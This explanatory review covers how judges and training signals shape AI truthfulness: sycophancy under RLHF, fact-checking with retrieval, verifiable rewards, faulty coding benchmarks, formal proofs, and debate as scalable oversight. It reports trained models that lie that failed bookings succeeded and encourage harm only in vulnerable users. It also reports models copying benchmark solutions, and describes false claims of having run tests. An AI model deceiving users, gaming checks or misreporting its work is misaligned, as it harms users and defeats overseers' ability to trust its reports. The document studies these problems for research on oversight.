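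The trial with users was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied on their approval. If users like being agreed with, their approval will favour a sycophantic model in both training and the trial. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

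This is evidence from a real product, but it comes from the company's own early assessment, which gives no figures and does not separate the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes.

### Training on users' feedback

Companies have good reasons to train on feedback from users, because it is free and shows what each person wants. But users often know less than hired raters about what the model has done, and they may reward help that harms them later.

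In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from users simulated by language models. They started from a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one scenario, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip.

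In another scenario, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged only them. Averaging feedback over all users gives little protection, because the model can earn good ratings from the 2% by encouraging them and from everyone else by giving sound advice.

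The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when such data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not change, especially when the model misled only a few users.

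The users and their feedback were artificial, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reward such behaviour. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but not how often real users would reward it. Larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also became more harmful, though all these models are now old.

Feedback can also favour vague or misleading language that contains no outright lie. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a test where the model acted as a shopping assistant, all four kinds also became more common.

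### When training increases agreement

Training against a reward model does not always increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(sr), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If m₁ is the average of e^(sr) over the answers that agree with the user and m₀ is the average over those that correct the user, the share that agree after training is

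p′ = p m₁ / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]

So agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls if it is smaller.

| Agrees before training | m₁ / m₀ | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 20% | 1/3 | 8% |
| 1% | 3 | 3% |

As the last row shows, a model that already rejects a falsehood almost every time is fairly safe, because it rarely gives the agreeing answers that training would amplify.

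The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

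The next experiment used best-of-n sampling with a standard model. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and made corrections more common on the rest. The same optimisation can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher. The measurements are recent, but they come from public reward models, and the companies behind the leading assistants may use better ones.

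Raters who usually prefer agreement can still produce a reward model that favours corrections, because a few comparisons in which they firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer to hear one. Under the standard formula for reward models, the result depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours corrections.

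Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this, but it would help explain why feedback from users is riskier than feedback from independent raters.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract (1/s) ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward for agreeing answers when m₁ exceeds m₀. In the first row of the table, this would keep agreement at 20%. But the correction applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers need to know which beliefs are false. They also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit an unreliable one, for instance by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out.

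### Tests that reward guessing

Even a judge with a perfect answer key can reward unjustified confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Students also guess in exams that do not penalise mistakes.

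Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and penalise mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2.

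They argue that adding a few separate tests for invented facts will not be enough while the main tests developers use to compare models still reward guessing. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from such tests and how much comes from raters who prefer a confident tone.

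## What changes when the judge can look things up, run tests or read a formal proof?

On an exam with an answer key, like those Kalai and colleagues discuss, a grader can compare every answer with the right one. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no key, so a judge has to check the answer against something else, such as a published source, the result of running a program or the rules of logic. Warnings and instructions mostly made AI judges stricter with right and wrong answers alike, but outside evidence can raise d′ because it adds information that the answer's author did not choose.

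### Looking up one claim at a time

Long answers are often right in some places and wrong in others, so researchers check them claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact. A search engine looks for documents about each claim, and a model judges whether the documents support it. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the documents support.

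Suppose a user asks when Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections. A chatbot answers 1959, and adds that Switzerland held a referendum on the matter that February and that Swiss citizens vote directly on many laws. The retrieved pages contradict the date but support the other two claims. The answer's precision is 67%, even though it gets the user's question wrong, because precision gives every claim the same weight. Precision also measures whether the retrieved pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a false claim passes if the pages repeat it.

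Checking this way takes time and money. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it costs $4 for a person to verify one long answer. An automatic tool called VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which the researchers cut to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

### Finding evidence or finding the verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much looking things up helps models judge political claims. They gave 15 models about 6,000 statements that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each statement had received, or indicate that there was too little information.

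The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For a single label, let P be the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and R the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels, with 1 as a perfect score. A model that answers "Mostly true" where PolitiFact said "True" gets no credit, so a low score can include many near misses.

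Models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models trained to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one scored slightly lower than its ordinary counterpart. This is unsurprising, since longer reasoning can't supply a fact missing from a model's memory, such as how a senator voted.

Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by 0.35 and that of GPT-4o by 0.50, from 0.27 to roughly 0.77. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it, and almost never linked to a page. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's models cited came from sites that NewsGuard rates as generally credible. Many of the results that Aslett and colleagues' participants got when they looked up false stories were of lower quality.

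The best results came when the researchers supplied the evidence themselves. They had a model summarise PolitiFact's articles and gave each tested model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. GPT-4o then scored up to 0.90.

That result is less impressive than it looks because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary about the claim being tested was among the top three 96% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the verdict without weighing any evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it, but their experiment cannot show this because the information included the verdict. Ordinary search has the same problem to a lesser degree, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

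In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results, so their models had to reach a verdict from other evidence. According to DeVerna and colleagues, accuracy on the six-point scale was low and inconsistent, ranging from 0 to 86% depending on the label. Quelle and Bovet's models were older still, so the missing pages do not explain all of the difference between the studies.

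Copying a good fact-checker's verdict is still useful for finding out whether a claim is true. It means trusting an expert, as Goldman's novice does, and it fails for claims that no fact-checker has examined yet. DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may do worse on breaking news for this reason. All the models they tested have since been superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

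### Training on claims that check out

Developers can also use these checks as rewards in training. Precision alone makes a poor reward, because an answer with one safe fact scores as well as one with fifty correct facts. Rewarding detail as well doesn't solve the problem, because a model can add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

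They therefore added a term for relevance:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μV

V is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different versions of this reward, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the untrained model's.

| What the reward included | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
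|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a little detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and much more detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The training that produced the most precise answers also produced the ones GPT-4o rated lowest, because the model had added true statements that were barely relevant to the question. The relevance term fixed this, but it depends on an AI judge that doesn't look anything up, so surface cues can still influence the reward, though they count for less. The evidence that the answers stayed helpful also comes from an AI judge, since no people rated them.

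In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward. A checking model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B with this reward, a claim-by-claim score from VeriScore, and a general quality score from an AI judge.

| Reward used in training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
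|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| AI judge's score for quality | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Claim-by-claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| All-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% |

This is unusually direct evidence of what checking adds, because the model and training method were the same and only the reward differed. Training on the AI judge's score made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

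The model trained on the all-or-nothing check became more selective. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short factual questions, it said "I don't know" 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. Training encourages the model to say "I don't know" because that answer contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward.

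An all-or-nothing reward also favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has no errors 60% of the time, but one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. When the researchers let the model move further from its original behaviour, it began to give brief, uninformative answers. They prevented this by using a stronger KL penalty to keep the model closer to that behaviour. An invented detail can also pass the check if none of the retrieved pages mentions the subject, because the check looks for contradictions.

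Style mattered again when the researchers asked the same checking model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, with nothing else changed. The trained model learned to write in styles that the checker favoured. A judge with access to evidence can therefore still reward presentation if the scoring allows it.

None of these checks measures what an answer leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses this gap by listing, for each question, the information a good answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist of facts, along with a reward model that predicts truthfulness, so that training needs no live searches. This saves time, but the reward model scores answers without looking anything up, so the model being trained could learn to exploit its mistakes.

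### Running the answer

Mathematics and programming allow firmer checks. A computer can compare a model's final number with the known answer, or run the model's code to test whether it works. A training reward based on such a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward. Polished writing cannot raise this reward, because the check doesn't depend on how the answer reads.

Programmers mostly check code with unit tests. Each test runs a piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. For example, a test might check that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass that test, so programmers need many varied tests to catch errors, and the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' study wrote too few.

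Optimisation makes small gaps in the tests matter more. Suppose one wrong program in a hundred passes the tests. A single wrong attempt will probably fail, but 100 independent wrong attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one that passes. Training then makes programs like that one more common.

Tests can also reject correct work. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a change to fix it. The change must pass every test, and the model never sees the tests. Some tests failed before the original repair and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass.

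OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore faulty, although three developers had vetted every task before it was included. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

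The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests call a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never gives, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered features the description didn't mention. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

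Unfair tests can favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes, so its pass was partly due to memory. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its endorsement after finding that about 30% of those tasks were flawed too, as The Decoder reports.

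Maintainers, who decide which changes a project adopts, may also reject code that passes fair tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review changes written by models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, along with the original human repairs. They would have turned down many of the AI changes that passed the tests. Tests check what a program does on certain inputs, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

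The people who run a test also have to keep models from cheating. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that some models taking SWE-Bench Pro had copied solutions from such histories.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A unit test tries some inputs, whereas a mathematical proof has to cover every case. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. If any step does not follow from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results, Lean rejects the proof, regardless of how elegant the writing is or how good the author's reputation is.

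In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, written by about 100 mathematicians, runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

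The translation exposed errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which generations of experts had relied on. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way. The fault had stood for nearly 40 years, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

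A reader can trust the result without reading all 43 million lines, but still needs to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean cannot check that these match what mathematicians mean. If somebody had defined "sporadic group", one of the categories on the list, so loosely that it covered every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and useless.

The axioms behind a formal proof need checking too. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification theorem for finite simple groups in Lean without proving it. In place of the proofs, it uses an axiom that supplies a proof of any statement. With that axiom Lean accepts the classification, but it would also accept that 1 equals 2. Van Doorn declared the axiom openly, since the aim was only to state the theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind any result, so a reader can quickly find such a shortcut.

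A separate team at Tsinghua University has formalised four of the classification's main theorems. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that one of the team's central difficulties was deciding whether the Lean text was faithful to the original papers. The system sends its translations to independent review and hands doubtful cases to people. An unfaithful translation in the middle of a proof cannot make the final theorem false, because Lean checks that the steps fit together. But it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the published proof was right.

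### A claim that anyone can check

Some mathematical claims can be checked without special software. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules made of polynomials that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if such a rule always gives different outputs for inputs close to each other, it must also give different outputs for inputs far apart.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample with three variables. Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The rule turns x, y and z into

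(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The top line is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the middle line is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the bottom line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two inputs therefore have the same output. The remaining step is to calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Because it is never zero, the rule does not give neighbouring points the same output.

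Tao says this is extremely quick to verify, but thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the rule by brute force. A typical rule of this size would have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once, with far fewer coefficients to adjust. The claim was hard to find but easy to check, which is the best situation for a judge who is weaker than the author.

Alpöge announced the result on X with the words quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Anyone who screened claims by tone might have scrolled past it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), published the same day, checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean.

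An answer from memory was much less reliable. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes a question its writer asked Claude a couple of days later, about what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied fluently and confidently that the premise was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample, which had been true the week before.

### "I have checked this"

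The Jacobian conjecture also has a history of mistaken proofs. In 2004 a mathematician announced that a colleague had proved the two-dimensional case, which is still open. He wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and that the proof was correct. But it had a flaw, and the talks planned to present it never took place, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*. His report was good evidence because it was honest and came from an expert, but other mathematicians couldn't tell from it whether his checking had missed something.

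A language model's report that it has checked something is weaker evidence than the check itself, because the model can write "I ran the tests and they all passed" without running any. If raters reward such claims without verifying them, training will make the claims more common, whether or not the model runs more tests. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned to report failed bookings as successful.

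In the booking case, a log would have exposed the false report. Whenever a model uses a tool, the surrounding software logs the command, the time and the result. Suppose a coding assistant says that all 40 tests passed. The statement is false if the log contains no command to run tests, or if it shows 38 passes and two failures. For a search, the log shows the query, the pages that came back and whether the model opened the page it cites.

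A log is reliable evidence that a model ran a check only if the software writes the log and the model cannot alter it. A model's written reasoning does not qualify, because the model writes it. That reasoning can still be revealing, as when GPT-5.2 mentioned the release notes it remembered, but a model might also rely on memory without mentioning it. Even a perfect log shows only that a check took place and how it came out. It doesn't show whether the check was thorough, since forty passed tests may all cover the easy cases.

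A hurried rater doesn't have time to read logs, but a program can do part of the checking. For example, it can easily compare the number of tests a model reports with the number in the log. Developers could then base the reward on the log and ignore the model's claims about how careful it was.

Companies' reports about their models should also be checked. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use Google's account of what its agents had built to argue for independent evaluation.

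### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

If models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, their results on those tasks may be a misleading guide to how well they do other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI could automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own first tests, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

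Training is a plausible explanation, because developers can run a mechanical check on huge numbers of attempts, while expert reviews are slow and expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that two models trained to reason made more factual errors in long answers than their ordinary counterparts. Factual precision was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B. The researchers suspect this happened because such training had concentrated on mathematics and code. Both models are old now, but the results show that progress on checkable tasks doesn't automatically carry over to others.

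There is less evidence that the gap is growing. One round of rejected papers shows a gap, but only repeated rounds, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run, can show whether it is widening. Faults in the tests also make the comparison less clear, since memorised answers raise scores on verifiable tasks and unfair tests lower them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues accept in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what models can do in practice.

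The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves. For decades, only specialists reading thousands of pages could check the classification of finite simple groups, but in 2026 a computer could do it. Checking claim by claim can now measure part of a long answer's quality, though much less reliably than a computer can check a proof. The search for the Jacobian counterexample was open-ended, and only its result was easy to verify.

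Mathematics is unusually well suited to mechanical checking because its claims can be made exact. Nobody has written a mechanical check for whether a change suits a software project or whether a research question is worth asking. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR and the experts who reviewed the agents' papers had to read the work and judge it themselves.

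## How can a judge oversee claims that it cannot check by itself?

Expert reviewers can judge work only if they understand it and have time to read it. Otherwise, someone else can search the work for a part that the reviewers can check. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and many of their proposals have another model do the searching.

Suppose a ferry sinks and an inquiry publishes a 600-page report. An editor asks a chatbot whether the report clears the captain. The chatbot says yes and gives an argument with dozens of steps, too many for the editor to check before the paper goes to press. Another chatbot, the critic, looks for errors and disputes one step, the claim that the captain had no warning before the ferry left at 9:15. The first chatbot replies that the first entry about the bow door in the ship's log is from 9:40. The critic then quotes page 412 of the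 report: "At 8:50 the mate told the captain that the door would not lock." The editor finds the sentence on page 412 and can reject the argument after reading only that page.

This method saves the editor even more work when the argument is longer. If every claim rests on three others, an argument six levels deep has 3⁶ = 729 basic steps. The chatbots can follow their disagreement down a single branch, so the editor has to check only one of those steps.

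A critic's failure to find a flaw is harder to interpret. Suppose the critic objects to 90% of faulty arguments and never to sound ones. It is then 10 times as likely to stay silent about a sound argument as about a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 10), so an editor who started at 50% confidence in the argument should move to 91% when the critic doesn't object. If the critic catches only 30% of faulty arguments, the ratio is about 1.4 and the editor should be 59% confident.

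### Debate and its early tests

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models through debates in which two copies of a model defend different answers in short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and that copy wins while the other loses. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

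Part of debate's appeal comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who reads a single argument can settle only questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

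A board game with a limited number of moves shows why. To prove on paper that White can force a win, an author would have to answer every possible line of play by Black, and there may be more of these than anyone could read. But if two perfect players play a single game, a judge who knows only the rules can see who wins. If the players make mistakes, the result of one game proves much less.

In the first experiment, two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw little else. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could only reveal pixels, so they could not use rhetoric.

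In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judges had only limited access to. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. According to a review of this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models also helped weaker models to judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly when they could see all the evidence themselves.

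When the judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting the relevant passage, as the critic did for the editor. A judge who already has all the evidence instead needs help working out what follows from it.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this second kind of help. A strong model, the proposer, answered a question. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the two argued their cases over two rounds. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. Unlike the experts in many earlier experiments, neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

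The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

The table shows the gain in macro F1, which here gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts that were based on a real check.

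| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Real checks, consultancy | Real checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
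| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of its verdicts with consultancy and in 8.3% with debate. This is useful in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to give more answers like it.

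Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler method for this kind of task, with one answer, one critique and one judge. They also tried adding a second consultant on programs, but this still did worse than debate.

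They explain the results by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's objection. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The study cannot show how much each condition matters, because both failed together in these pairings and there were only five pairings in all.

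Some of the first gain in the table came from the instructions, which made the Qwen judge too suspicious of answers it saw without a critic. With simpler instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions but the larger Qwen model as judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points, because that judge needed less help.

Critics may also struggle to keep up as the models they criticise improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. That study and a later one by McAleese and others found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

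### Checking, shortcuts and rationalisation

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and sort the verdicts by the reasoning given, to see how the judges handled objections.

In verification, the judge does some work of its own. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with n points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program being judged rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's own examples and a trivial case, and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, which is below the minimum of 5. The program built a tree with a total of 5 anyway, so the judge rejected the program.

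A judge takes a shortcut when it relies on the debate without doing its own checks, often by repeating a debater's claim as if that were a check. The two weakest judges took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of the cases where they accepted a wrong program. In one case, a program failed when its input was 0, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table of checks in which it invented a special rule for 0 that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

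Judges may also check an answer only against the proposer's account of the problem, a failure called frame inheritance. This accounted for 89% to 100% of wrong acceptances on the puzzles. For example, a proposer said that an output grid consisted of four copies of the input, some flipped. The judge confirmed that rows of the answer fitted this description, but never tested the rule on a worked example that contradicted it.

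When judges rejected correct answers, they usually did so through rationalisation, in which a judge argues its way to a wrong verdict. One judge overruled both debaters, claiming that a program would fail when a variable was −1, although the line above prevented that.

Critics invented objections too, but rarely on the puzzles. They disagreed with a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates. The researchers think false objections are easier to expose on puzzles because a false rule has to fit several worked examples. Suppose a puzzle's examples turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 5 into 5, 4, 4. A critic could say the rule is to sort the numbers from largest to smallest. But if another example turns 2, 9, 1 into 1, 9, 2, any reader can see that the critic is wrong and the rule is to reverse the list.

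A false account of what a program does has no such examples to contradict it. One critic traced a correct program step by step, but left out a line that lowered a counter each time round a loop, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. Someone who ran the program would see that it printed 3, but a judge who only read the trace would have to find the missing line. When the proposer pointed it out, the critic repeated the trace.

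This explanation is plausible, but different models worked on the two kinds of task, so some of the difference may come from the models. The labels also come from a single AI reviewer whose work no person had checked, and both the reviewer and one of the judges it rated, Opus 4.5, were Claude models. These problems are a reason to doubt Opus 4.5's perfect scores. They are less likely to explain why gpt-oss-20B's rate of real checks fell from 82% to 31%, since the same reviewer labelled both conditions.

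### Can people without expertise do it?

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of participants who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

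The debate group's sixteen-point improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below 50%. Tossing a coin for their second answer would have gained them almost nine of those points. The group was also so small that its final score of 57.6% could be luck. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. This is better evidence that the debates were informative, although the rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

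Discussion added nothing to these gains, but accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined people's separate verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones. Confident verdicts were also more likely to be right. Of the verdicts that people were at least 85% sure of, 75.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. Only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident.

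The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

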